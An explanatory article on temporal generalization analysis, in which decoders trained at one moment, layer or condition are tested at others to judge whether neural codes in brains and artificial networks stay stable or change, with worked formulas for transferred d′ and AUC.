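# Temporal generalization of decoders: testing whether a neural code stays stable or changes

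## Decoders, neural codes and the question of persistence

Temporal generalization tests whether a brain or an artificial neural network carries a piece of information in the same pattern of activity over time. A researcher fits a decoder, a small statistical model that predicts some content (for instance, which picture an animal saw) from the activity at one moment, then applies it, without refitting, to activity from other moments. If the predictions stay accurate, the pattern the decoder relies on has persisted or returned. If they fall to chance or become systematically wrong while a freshly fitted decoder still succeeds, the content remains but its pattern has changed.

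A standard memory task for monkeys gives a concrete case. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, analyzed recordings in which a macaque fixed its gaze on a point at the center of a screen. A white circle appeared for half a second at one of four places around that point and vanished. Three seconds later the central point went out, and the monkey had 400 milliseconds to move its eyes to where the circle had been, for a drop of juice. Nothing on the screen gave the answer away during the wait. Yet from 698 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the researchers could tell the cue locations apart all the way through the cue and the delay. (Their measure was a correlation between two halves of the trials, which they treat as analogous to a trained decoder.)

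So the location never disappeared from the recorded population. The same neurons may have signaled it from start to finish, or one group may have taken over from another several times. Meyers (2018), in *Dynamic population coding and its relationship to working memory*, describes how the field began with the first explanation, based on single neurons that maintained a raised firing rate, and has since given more weight to the second.

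### Population patterns and linear decoders

Suppose a researcher counts the spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) of *n* neurons in a short time window. The *n* counts are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron, or one axis per sensor if the recordings come from sensors outside the head. The point moves during a trial. Because neurons respond slightly differently each time, repeated trials with the same cue give a cloud of points.

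A linear decoder turns each point into a score by multiplying every coordinate by a weight and adding up:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The decoder outputs content A if the score exceeds a threshold and B otherwise. The weights define a direction in the space, and the threshold sets a flat boundary across it. The less the clouds for A and B overlap along that direction, the better the decoder works. The vector from the average point for B to the average point for A is called the class difference, and most of what follows concerns whether and how it changes over time. The simplest decoders use the class difference as their weights. Others also correct for noise that neurons share, so their weights can point in a somewhat different direction.

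Neuroscientists have a particular reason to favor weighted sums, because a neuron does something similar with the signals it receives through its synapses. For this reason, Meyers, Freedman and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Population Coding of Category Information in Inferior Temporal and Prefrontal Cortex*, argued that linear decoding accuracy indicates how much information is available to downstream neurons. Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex*, went further and built their decoder as a simulated neuron that fired when a weighted sum of its smoothed inputs crossed a threshold.

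### Held-out trials, chance level and AUC

With hundreds of axes and a limited number of trials, a fitting procedure can nearly always find weights that separate the trials it was given, even if it is only fitting noise. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they fit the decoder on some of the trials, test it on the rest, and repeat until every trial has been used for testing. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) show why this is necessary in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*. Twenty volunteers looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects while magnetic sensors recorded their brain activity. When the decoder was tested on the same trials it was trained on, its accuracy in classifying the pictures was above chance even before they appeared.

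How researchers split the trials also affects how a decoding score can be interpreted. If pictures of the same car appear in both the training and test sets, a decoder can succeed by using that car's appearance, so the score provides little evidence about animacy itself. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore hold out all trials of an object together. The same rule applies when the decoder is trained and tested at different moments, because two moments of one trial can share noise.

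A decoder's score is meaningful only when compared with chance, the score that guessing would achieve. Chance is 50 percent for two equally frequent contents. Meyers and colleagues also tried to decode which of 42 similar images a monkey was viewing, where chance is 2.4 percent. Their score of 17.5 percent in the inferior temporal cortex, an area concerned with recognizing objects, looks low but is about seven times chance.

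Another weakness of percent correct is that it can fall when a decoder is tested at a new time, even if the difference between the average responses to A and B stays the same. For example, a single neuron might fire on average 20 spikes per second for A and 10 for B, with bell-shaped noise whose standard deviation is 10. A decoder with a threshold at 15 is then 69 percent correct. If the neuron fires 20 spikes per second more for both contents later in the trial, almost every trial lands above the old threshold, so the decoder nearly always outputs A and its accuracy drops to about 53 percent.

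For this reason, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen A trial scores higher than a randomly chosen B trial. Chance is 0.5, perfect separation is 1, and a value below 0.5 means that B trials tend to score higher than A trials. In the example, the AUC is 0.76 both before and after the rise in firing. A related quantity, d′, is the distance between the two averages along the decoder's axis, divided by the standard deviation of the noise; in the example, d′ is 1. When the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for both contents, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

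### Why an accuracy curve cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually track a content over time by fitting a new decoder at each moment and testing it at that same moment. The performance curve from these matched decoders shows when the content is available, but it does not show whether the weights at one moment resemble those at the next.

Two neurons are enough to see this. Give both of them independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 spikes per second, and let the content always make a difference of 10 in one neuron and none in the other. Every matched decoder then has an AUC of 0.76, and the curve is flat. What happens to a decoder fitted early in the trial and tested late depends on where the difference has gone:

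| Code | A minus B, early | A minus B, late | Matched decoder, late | Early decoder tested late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | neuron 1: +10 | neuron 1: +10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | neuron 1: +10 | neuron 2: +10 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | neuron 1: +10 | neuron 1: −10 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

In a stable code, the class difference keeps the same direction over the period studied, though it may grow or shrink, making the content easier or harder to decode. In a dynamic code, the class difference changes direction while the content stays decodable. The extreme case is a reversed code, in which the class difference reverses direction, so a decoder trained before the reversal and tested after it scores below chance. A score reliably below 0.5 shows that the old axis still separates the contents, but with the signs exchanged.

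Much real data lies in between. If the class difference in the two-neuron example turned by 60 degrees, the early decoder would still reach an AUC of 0.64 late in the trial, worse than a matched decoder but better than chance. *Static and dynamic coding in distinct cell types during associative learning* calls a code static if a decoder performs equally well whichever time bins it is trained and tested on, and dynamic if it performs well only when those bins are close in time. These labels don't distinguish a 60-degree turn from a 90-degree one, so the size of the drop in performance matters too.

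Recordings confirm that a flat curve is ambiguous. In *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017) had two monkeys report the direction in which a cloud of dots had moved. The dots stayed visible during the delay on some trials and had to be remembered on others. The accuracy of matched decoders stayed fairly level throughout the delay in both conditions. The researchers then tested each decoder across the delay and counted the moments when it did not do significantly worse than at the moment it was trained on. These moments made up 70 percent of the delay with visible dots but only 33 percent with remembered dots. A non-significant loss is weak evidence that two patterns are the same, so these percentages should not be read as measurements of how long a code lasts. The difference between the conditions is harder to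 dismiss because it comes from the same neurons. Even for remembered directions, though, nearly all the decoders stayed above chance when tested at other moments, so the pattern had changed only in part.

A neural code can also change completely or reverse. Nikolić and colleagues flashed letters at lightly anesthetized cats and found that the best weights for telling two letters apart could change sign as often as every 50 to 100 milliseconds. Decoders fell to chance away from their training interval, and one trained on activity from 350 to 450 milliseconds did worse than chance on activity from 150 to 250 milliseconds.

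### What each kind of recording adds up

The axes of the space represent different things in different experiments. Electrodes fine enough to detect spikes record the output of one or a few neurons. Meyers and colleagues, like many others, recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions and combined them afterwards into a "pseudo-population", which loses any noise the neurons would have shared if recorded together.

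Implanted electrodes can also record the local field potential, a slower voltage. *Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) explains that this signal reflects a larger group of neurons near the electrode, including their synaptic inputs. Such implants are rare in people because only a medical need can justify the surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which sum the synaptic currents of very large numbers of neurons active in synchrony. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that such currents produce outside the head. Each EEG or MEG sensor therefore records a mixture of many neurons' activity, and a direction in "sensor space" is a direction among these mixtures. Different neurons can become active without changing the pattern that the sensors record.

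### Depth and position in place of time

Artificial networks allow the same test, and researchers can read out every unit exactly. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear decoder, called a probe, to the activations of each layer in networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last.

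Like an accuracy curve over time, this accuracy curve over depth doesn't show whether the representation stays the same or changes. Alain and Bengio ask whether successive layers of such a network gradually refine one representation or replace it with a different one. The error could fall in either case. To tell which is happening, one has to train a probe on one layer and test it on another.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that suits this experiment well. A transformer first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector of numbers to each token position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at that position and, through an operation called attention, from the vectors at other positions (in models that generate text, only earlier ones). It then adds the update to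 what was there:

*h*(layer *l* + 1, position *p*) = *h*(layer *l*, position *p*) + update

The running vector, called the residual stream, has the same number of dimensions at every layer and token position. A researcher can therefore use either depth or position in place of time, applying a probe fitted at layer 10 to layer 20, or a probe fitted on one token to a much later token, without any conversion.

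The analogy is loose in one respect. A brain's activity from two seconds ago is gone, whereas a transformer can still read the vectors at earlier positions through attention. So even if a probe fails at a later token, the model may still have access to the content at the position where it first appeared.

### How the method got its name

Population studies in the 2000s used the test before it had a settled name. Meyers and colleagues trained a decoder on each time window of a task in which monkeys sorted images into cats and dogs, and tested it on every other window. They arranged the results in a grid of training times against test times, now called the generalization matrix. Accuracy was highest where the two times matched, so they concluded that the pattern that carried the category changed during the trial. Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control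 in Prefrontal Cortex*, called their version "cross-temporal" classification. The same year, Meyers's software package, described in *The neural decoding toolbox*, plotted a "temporal cross-training matrix".

King and Dehaene gave the method its usual name, temporal generalization, in 2014. They brought together published matrices from single neurons and from MEG, noted that researchers had used the approach only sporadically, and proposed it as a general tool for working out the order of mental operations. They simulated seven kinds of neural dynamics, including a sustained pattern, a chain of successive patterns and a reactivated pattern, which all gave the same accuracy curve and could be distinguished only in the matrix. Older names are still used, such as "temporal cross-classification" in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction*.

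### Decodable and used

A decoder is a tool that the experimenter applies to recorded activity. When it succeeds, the activity differs between the contents in a way that a weighted sum can detect, but the difference may have little to do with the process under study. Grootswagers and colleagues give the example of a person who always presses the left button for "animate", which could let a decoder do well by detecting the hand movement. They swapped the buttons between blocks of trials to rule this out.

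Even when a decoder tracks the intended content, the rest of the brain may not use that signal. King and Dehaene point out that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, contains all the information needed to identify a face, but in a tangled form that later areas have to untangle. A powerful enough nonlinear decoder might still extract the identity there. They therefore recommend simple decoders, ideally ones that fail on the same trials as the person or animal.

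Alain and Bengio report an example from an artificial network that had not yet been trained. Its weights were still random, but passing images of handwritten digits through its layers cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent. The digits were thus very easy to decode before the network had learned to classify them.

If a code persists unchanged, a fixed readout, meaning one set of weights applied at every moment, could recover the content. Testing whether the brain or the model has such a readout requires interventions that alter the activity and measure what changes downstream. The locust's smell system shows that downstream neurons can respond less to a stable code than to a changing one. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* describes how an odor sets off a series of different patterns in one group of neurons before the activity settles. The neurons that receive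 their output respond most strongly while the patterns are changing and become relatively quiet once the code is stable.

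## Building the train-by-test matrix and reading its shapes

The two-neuron example compared one early moment with one late moment. A generalization matrix makes the same comparison for every pair of moments in a trial, so a researcher doesn't have to guess in advance when a code might change.

### The procedure

1. Slice time. Line up the trials on one event, usually the onset of a stimulus, and cut each trial into short slices. For their MEG recordings, Grootswagers and colleagues kept the period from 100 milliseconds before each picture to 600 milliseconds after it, in steps of 5 milliseconds, which gives about 140 slices.
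2. Train a decoder on each slice. Set some trials aside, for instance a fifth of them, and fit one decoder per slice on the rest, using only the activity in that slice.
3. Test each decoder at every slice. Apply it, without refitting, to the trials set aside. Then set aside a different fifth and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every trial has served as a test trial.
4. Fill the matrix. The average score of the decoder trained at time *t* and tested at time *t*′ goes into row *t* and column *t*′. The matched decoders fill the diagonal.
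5. Test for significance over clusters of neighboring cells.

With 140 slices and five splits of the trials, this takes 700 fits and 98,000 tests. The tests need little compute because a linear decoder only calculates a weighted sum.

A slice can hold more than one sample. *Temporal Dynamics of Ensemble Face Representations Under Magnocellular- and Parvocellular-Biased Visual Inputs*, a 2026 EEG study, used 30-millisecond windows with six samples from each of 60 electrodes, so each decoder had 360 weights. The windows advanced by 15 milliseconds, so adjacent rows and columns of the matrix shared half their data.

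Published matrices also differ in which axis shows training time. King and Dehaene put it on the vertical axis, so each row follows one pattern through the trial, and *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* does the same. *The Neural Representation of a Repeated Standard Stimulus in Dyslexia* and *The perceptual neural trace of memorable unseen scenes* put it on the horizontal axis. Squares and diagonal bands look the same either way, but a reader who mistakes one layout for the other will interpret every asymmetry backwards.

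### Held-out trials and AUC off the diagonal

If the training and test trials are the same, shared noise can raise scores off the diagonal even when the activity carries no information about the content. Suppose a researcher records *n* neurons, with noise that is independent across neurons, and *N* trials of each content. The decoder's weights are the difference between the two training averages, so they include some noise from every training trial. If each neuron's noise at *t*′ has a correlation of ρ with its noise at *t*, testing on the training trials gives a spurious d′ of about ρ√(2*n*/*N*). With 100 neurons, 50 trials per content and a correlation of only 0.3, d′ is 0.6, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.66 instead of the true 0.5. Noise correlations usually fade as the two times move apart, so the false scores would form a band along the diagonal that looks just like a dynamic code.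 *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes Subtend the Detection of Unexpected Sounds* avoids this problem by never testing at *t*′ on a trial used for training at *t*.

King and Dehaene prefer AUC to accuracy, and the choice matters most off the diagonal, where overall activity may be higher or lower than at the training time. As *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* explains, successful transfer measured by AUC means that the direction separating the categories is stable, though the cutoff between them may shift.

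### Significance over clusters of cells

A matrix with 140 slices has 19,600 cells. If the content could never be decoded, testing each cell separately at the 5 percent level would still make about 980 of them significant. But a correction that treated the tests as independent would be too strict, because values in neighboring cells tend to rise and fall together.

Most researchers test clusters instead. *Sensory modality- and load-dependent changes across cortical working memory representations* describes one common version, for a score where chance is zero. The researchers computed a t-value for each cell, grouped neighboring above-chance cells into clusters, and summed the t-values in each cluster. They then randomly flipped the signs of the scores, which should make no difference if the scores only vary around chance, and recorded the largest cluster sum. They repeated this 1,000 times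 to get a distribution of the largest sums expected by chance, and accepted a cluster in the original data only if its sum was extreme relative to that distribution (*p* < 0.05).

An alternative is to shuffle the content labels and retrain the decoders. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* used the same shuffled labels at every time point, so the chance matrices kept the temporal structure of the data. The 2026 EEG study used threshold-free cluster enhancement, which scores each cell by the strength and extent of the signal around it and so avoids an arbitrary cutoff for which cells join a cluster.

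A significant cluster far from the diagonal shows that some of the pattern carries over from the training time to the test time, though the pattern may still have changed. The cluster's edges are only approximate. Judging how much the pattern has changed requires knowing what the number in a cell measures.

### What a cell measures

Let δ(*t*) be the class difference at the training time and δ(*t*′) the class difference at the test time. Assume that the noise is Gaussian and has the same covariance matrix Σ at both times and for both contents. (Σ lists the noise variance of every axis and the covariance of every pair of axes.) The weights that best separate the contents at the training time are then

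*w* = Σ⁻¹δ(*t*)

At the test time, the average scores for A and B differ by *w*ᵀδ(*t*′), and the noise in the score has variance *w*ᵀΣ*w*. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the transferred d′:

d′(*t* → *t*′) = δ(*t*)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ(*t*′) / √(δ(*t*)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ(*t*))

This becomes simpler after noise whitening, a change of coordinates that stretches and rotates the activity space until the noise is equally large in every direction and uncorrelated between axes. The whitened class difference is *u*(*t*) = Σ^(−1/2)δ(*t*). The numerator is now the product of the lengths of *u*(*t*) and *u*(*t*′) and the cosine of the angle θ between them, while the denominator is the length of *u*(*t*), which cancels. What remains is the length of *u*(*t*′) times cos θ. For a matched decoder θ is zero, so that length is simply the matched d′ at the test time:

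d′(*t* → *t*′) = d′(*t*′ → *t*′) × cos θ

With AUC = Φ(d′/√2) and a matched d′ of 1.5, the formula gives the following scores:

| Angle between whitened class differences | cos θ | Transferred d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

The formula does not depend on the strength of the signal at the training time, so a cell should first be compared with the matched decoder in its own column, which is tested on the same data. Dividing the transferred d′ by that matched d′ gives an estimate of the cosine. When decoding is very good, the AUC can stay high despite a large turn. With a matched d′ of 4, a 60-degree turn, the same angle as in the second row of the table, lowers the AUC only from 0.998 to 0.92.

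Whitening can matter a great deal. Suppose two neurons have noise with a correlation of 0.5, and the content affects only neuron 1 early in the trial and only neuron 2 later. The raw class differences are perpendicular, so a decoder that used the early difference as its weights would have an AUC of 0.50 later in the trial. The best early decoder, however, gives neuron 2 a negative weight, half the size of neuron 1's, because subtracting neuron 2's activity cancels some of the shared noise. When the content later raises neuron 2's activity, this decoder's output falls. The whitened angle is 120 degrees, and with a matched d′ of 1.5 the AUC is 0.30, which is below chance even though neither neuron has reversed its preference.

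Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a closely related result for artificial networks. They consider a probe that learns to tell squares from circles using red shapes only and then has to classify blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−α‖*u*‖ / 2σ)

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of the class difference among blue shapes, σ is the noise along the probe's axis, and α is the cosine between the class differences for red and for blue. The error is one half when α is zero and higher when α is negative. In a network trained on synthetic data, the formula closely matched the measured error as α changed over the course of training.

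The proof also holds if "red" and "blue" stand for two moments, two layers or two token positions. Unlike the formula for d′, it uses the raw class difference as the probe's weights, without whitening, so α is an ordinary cosine. Yang and colleagues also move the threshold to the midpoint between the two blue averages, which protects percent correct from the overall shifts that led King and Dehaene to prefer AUC. When the noise is uncorrelated and equally large on every axis, the two formulas agree, and the probe would be about 77, 65, 50 and 35 percent correct for the four angles in the table.

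### Seven simulated structures

If the signal is equally strong throughout, the matrix is in effect a map of the cosines between class differences at different times. King and Dehaene's seven simulations show what shapes such a map can take:

| Structure | Simulated activity | Shape in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Three brain regions, each active at a separate time | Separate patches on the diagonal |
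| Sustained | One process that stays active | A square |
| Chain | Different regions active one after another | A band along the diagonal |
| Reactivated | A region that becomes active again later | Additional patches away from the diagonal |
| Oscillating | A pattern that reverses | Patches below chance |
| Ramping | Activity that slowly grows | Slightly different scores on the two sides of the diagonal |
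| Jittered | Activity whose onset varies between trials | Shapes blurred horizontally and vertically |

The width of a chain's band depends on how much successive patterns overlap. Suppose each pattern has a cosine of 0.5 with the next one and 0 with all others, and the matched d′ is always 1.5. Then every row has an AUC of 0.86 on the diagonal, 0.70 on either side of it and 0.50 everywhere else. In a sustained structure, every cell would have an AUC of 0.86.

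*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* measures this contrast. The researchers timed how long each decoder stayed above chance when tested across the trial, then compared the average with how long the diagonal stayed above chance. The two durations match if one pattern lasts the whole time, but the average is much shorter if the code is a chain of patterns. The measure depends on statistical power, because a weak but lasting pattern drops below significance sooner than a strong one.

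Real matrices often combine these structures. *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* reports that decoders best distinguished the objects people saw at about 120 and 200 milliseconds after an object appeared. Decoders did not transfer between the two peaks, so different patterns carried the information, as in the isolated or the chain structure. But there was some evidence that decoders from the first peak worked again between about 350 and 500 milliseconds, which would be a reactivation. An ordinary accuracy curve would have shown the two peaks but not the return of the earlier pattern. Grootswagers and colleagues saw something similar when they decoded whether a picture showed an animate object. Transfer was best close to the diagonal, but decoders also transferred to some extent between 150–200 and 300–500 milliseconds.

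A decoder can also pick up a pattern that comes and goes. King and Dehaene describe an experiment in which a decoder was trained while people looked at indoor or outdoor scenes and tested while they held the scenes in memory. Its performance rose and fell four to eight times per second, as though the pattern recurred in cycles. Performance stayed above chance overall, so the pattern was returning with its original sign. In the simulated oscillation, the pattern reverses, and a decoder trained at one peak does worse than chance half a cycle later. If the content lies along a single axis throughout, the class difference must pass through zero as it reverses, and at that moment even the matched decoder fails. A matched score that stays high during the reversal therefore suggests that the class difference turns through other directions.

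Jitter makes a brief pattern look longer than it is on any single trial, so variable timing can pass for a stable code.

### Ramping and the direction of the asymmetry

King and Dehaene's account of the ramping structure seems to conflict with the formula. They report that decoders transfer slightly better when trained on strong signals and tested on weaker ones than the other way round. According to the formula, the strength of the test signal should determine how well a decoder transfers. If d′ grows from 0.5 early in the trial to 2 late in the trial and the class difference keeps its direction, a decoder trained early and tested late reaches an AUC of 0.92, while one trained late and tested early reaches only 0.64.

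The formula assumes ideal weights, though, and a real decoder has to estimate its weights from a limited number of trials. Its error is easiest to calculate in whitened coordinates. Write *d*(*t*) for the matched d′ that ideal weights would achieve at time *t*, which is also the length of the true class difference. An average over *N* trials has an error variance of 1/*N* on each axis, so the difference between two such averages has 2/*N*, and over *n* axes the squared length of the error comes to about 2*n*/*N*. In a space with many axes, this error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. The estimated direction is therefore off by an angle whose cosine is *d*(*t*)/√(*d*(*t*)² + 2*n*/*N*), and the transferred d′ becomes approximately

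d′(*t* → *t*′) ≈ *d*(*t*′) × cos θ × *d*(*t*) / √(*d*(*t*)² + 2*n*/*N*)

The last factor approaches 1 when the training signal is strong or the trials are many. With 100 axes and 50 trials per content, the ramp gives these AUCs:

| Trained on | Tested on | Ideal weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal (early) | Weak signal | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Weak signal (early) | Strong signal | 0.92 | 0.63 |
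| Strong signal (late) | Weak signal | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Strong signal (late) | Strong signal | 0.92 | 0.84 |

When the weights are estimated, training on strong signals helps. For the weak early data, the decoder trained late (0.60) beats the matched decoder (0.53) because its weights are more accurate. This supports the practical side of King and Dehaene's observation. But the asymmetry they describe is between the second and third rows, where the calculated value is still higher for training on the weak signal and testing on the strong one. Having fewer trials shrinks that advantage but never reverses it, because the same product of signals appears in both cells and only the square root differs.

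Simulations of a related problem agree with the calculation. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) simulated data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They created pairs of data sets with the same underlying pattern in 900 voxels and 16 trials per condition, and varied the amount of noise in each. When both data sets were equally noisy, transfer was the same in both directions. When their noise levels differed enough, transfer was better from the noisier data set to the cleaner one, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points. Two common types of linear decoder gave the same result.

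However, simulations in *Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* gave results closer to King and Dehaene's, with accuracy depending more on noise in the training data than in the test data. That decoder estimated the angle of a remembered pattern of stripes instead of separating two classes, so the two-class formula doesn't directly apply. The direction of the asymmetry seems to depend on the decoder and on how the data were simulated, which makes it poor evidence of a ramp. A rising diagonal together with cosines near 1 is better evidence.

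The same study avoids most of this difficulty by counting an off-diagonal cell as evidence of a dynamic code only if its score is significantly below those of both the diagonal cell in its row and the one in its column. One comparison is not enough because, by the approximate formula, a cell can fall below the diagonal score in its column when the training signal is weak, or below the one in its row when the test signal is weak, even if the class difference never changes direction. It cannot then fall below both, since the training signal would have to be both weaker and stronger than the test signal. When the researchers varied only the noise, in artificial data and in recordings from the primary visual cortex, no cells met the criterion. However, the criterion can miss a modest change in direction when signal strength differs a lot between the two times.

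### Training in one condition and testing in another

The training and test trials can also come from different experimental conditions. *Multivariate cross-classification* (2015) describes this as a general way to test whether a neural pattern is abstract, meaning that it carries over from one context to another. King and Dehaene combine it with temporal generalization. The rows of the matrix are then times in condition C and the columns are times in condition C′, and the best scores no longer have to lie on the diagonal.

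Suppose recognizing an object in condition C takes three stages, at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, each with its own pattern. If every stage occurs 50 milliseconds later in C′, the whole band moves 50 milliseconds toward later test times. If only the third stage is late, the band bends at that point. If C′ skips the second stage, the decoder trained at 200 milliseconds fails at every test time. If the second and third stages swap places, the decoder trained at 200 milliseconds works at 300, and the one trained at 300 works at 200. King and Dehaene simulated changes in the strength, timing, presence and order of the stages, and each produced a different matrix.

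Place cells provide evidence that brains can speed up or reverse a sequence of activity. These neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular location. The sequence in which they fire along a track recurs about 20 times faster during slow-wave sleep. It can also recur in reverse order. If decoders were trained on the running rat and tested on the resting one, fast replay would compress two seconds of training times into a tenth of a second of test times, and reverse replay would tilt the band of successful decoding the other way.

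A weaker signal can be mistaken for a delayed one. Grootswagers and colleagues simulated three data sets in which the signal began at 50 milliseconds and peaked at 100, but differed in strength. The weaker the signal, the later decoding became significant. The position of each row's peak is therefore better evidence of a delay than the first significant cell, because weakening a signal uniformly doesn't move its true peak.

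The rule about held-out trials is easier to follow when the decoder is tested on a separate condition because, as *Dissociating sensory from decision processes in human perceptual decision making* points out, trials need to be left out of training only when they belong to one of the classes the decoder was trained on. Comparing conditions fairly takes more care. If a researcher trains on all of C to test on C′, but on only four fifths of C to test on the rest of C, the decoders tested on C′ have the advantage of more training data. The study of phoneme sequences avoids such differences by training one set of decoders on all kinds of trial and sorting only the test trials into the groups to be compared. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* trains every decoder to tell the strongest stimulus from no stimulus, then tests it at each level of stimulus strength.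 Differences between the resulting matrices must come from the test data, through a change in either the pattern or its strength.

Transfer that works in only one direction is hard to interpret. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck discuss an fMRI experiment in which decoders of number transferred from written digits to groups of dots but not from dots to digits. The original researchers took this as support for a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to the number of dots also learn to respond to digits. Simulations by van den Hurk and Op de Beeck show that such a partial overlap can produce an asymmetry even with equal noise, but that a difference in signal strength between two identical patterns can also produce one.

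A two-neuron example shows how the cosine could help separate these explanations. In this example, dots affect both neurons and digits affect only the first, with a d′ of 1.5 per affected neuron and independent noise. Training on digits and testing on dots gives an AUC of 0.86, and the reverse gives 0.77. If digits instead affected both neurons in the same proportions as dots, but more weakly, with a total d′ of 1.5 against 2.1 for dots, the two AUCs would be 0.93 and 0.86. The asymmetry has the same direction in both cases, but dividing each transferred d′ by the matched d′ of the test condition gives a cosine of 0.71 for the partial overlap and 1 for the weaker copy. With real data, the matched scores also contain estimation error, so the comparison needs enough trials in both conditions to keep that error small.

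## Timing variation, noise and filtering that imitate a stable or changing code

The formula for transferred d′ assumes that every trial has the same timing and that the recording adds nothing to the class difference. Real experiments violate both assumptions, and the resulting patterns can look like a stable code, a chain or a reversal. Researchers have simulated or reanalyzed most of the common cases.

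### Stages that start at different times

If some trials reach a processing stage earlier than others, a decoder fitted at a single moment learns a blend of different stages. Suppose the code switches abruptly on every trial from pattern 1 to a perpendicular pattern 2 of equal strength, but the switch can come at any time between 200 and 400 milliseconds. At 250 milliseconds, three quarters of the trials still show pattern 1. At 350 milliseconds, only one quarter do. The average class differences at these two moments are

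¾δ₁ + ¼δ₂ and ¼δ₁ + ¾δ₂

and the cosine between them is 0.6. On any single trial the cosine is either 1 or 0, so an abrupt change looks like a gradual one.

Vidaurre, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Temporally Unconstrained Decoding Reveals Consistent but Time-Varying Stages of Stimulus Processing*, simulated a longer chain. Each of 200 two-second trials went through the same five patterns in the same order, but the patterns' durations varied, so the trials drifted out of step. The matrix was sharp at the start and became broad and blurry toward the end, as though the code had grown more persistent. The researchers attribute this to timing alone and write that all patterns lasted equally long, but in their settings the patterns' average durations rise from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so some of the broadening is genuine. The simulation also made the code look as if it had more patterns than it did.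 When the researchers grouped the decoders by the similarity of their weights, they found more than five groups, because blends of the five patterns looked like additional patterns.

Their remedy, temporally unconstrained decoding analysis (TUDA), fits a few decoders and estimates when each one applies in each trial. They tested it on MEG recordings from ten volunteers who judged whether striped patterns matched a remembered angle. Five decoders tended to become active in the same order throughout, but in a representative session they became active about 0.25 seconds earlier on trials with fast responses than on those with slow ones.

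TUDA is hard to cross-validate because estimating the timing of a held-out trial requires knowing the stimulus, which the decoder is supposed to predict. Vidaurre and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy obtained with shuffled labels. The response times are more convincing evidence that the timings are real, because the model never used them. In *Dissociable Components of Information Encoding in Human Perception*, Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich (2021) warn that some decoders could also specialize in one kind of content, such as faces, instead of one stage. Their new version therefore forces the decoders to follow a fixed order, so the order can no longer count as a finding.

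A simpler control is to align the trials to a different event. *Recurrent processes support a cascade of hierarchical decisions* decoded which finger pressed a button with a peak AUC of 0.85 with trials aligned to the stimulus and 0.94 with trials aligned to the press. Aligning to the press sharpens only the stages that are time-locked to the response, and it blurs those time-locked to the stimulus.

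### Rhythmic signals

If the decoded content affects a rhythm that starts at the same phase on every trial, and all sensors rise and fall together, the class difference stays on one axis and changes sign every half cycle. The matrix then shows a checkerboard of patches above and below chance. Decoders trained and tested at the same time point fail at each reversal, so their accuracy rises and falls twice per cycle. Higgins, van Es and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between frequency content and representational dynamics*, derive this frequency doubling mathematically and confirm it in MEG recordings.

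If the sensors are out of step with one another, the class difference can rotate instead. In the simplest case, with two perpendicular components of equal size a quarter cycle apart, the cosine between times *t* and *t*′ is

cos(2π*f*(*t* − *t*′))

where *f* is the frequency. The matrix shows stripes parallel to the diagonal, while the matched decoders succeed at every moment. At 7 cycles per second (7 Hz), transfer falls to chance 36 milliseconds from the diagonal, reverses fully at 71 milliseconds and recovers fully at 143. A single ongoing rhythm is enough to produce all of this.

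Vidaurre, Cichy and Woolrich looked for such effects in MEG recordings of 15 people who viewed 118 different images. They kept only frequencies below 10 Hz and split each signal into a slow trend and a remainder that oscillated mostly at 6 to 8 Hz. The oscillation contributed more to decoding when training and test times matched, and the slow trend contributed more to transfer between distant times. In one example participant, decoders of the oscillation performed below chance 25 to 75 milliseconds from the diagonal, roughly where a 7 Hz rhythm should reverse. King and Dehaene had listed such reversals as an open question in 2014, and oscillations are one plausible explanation.

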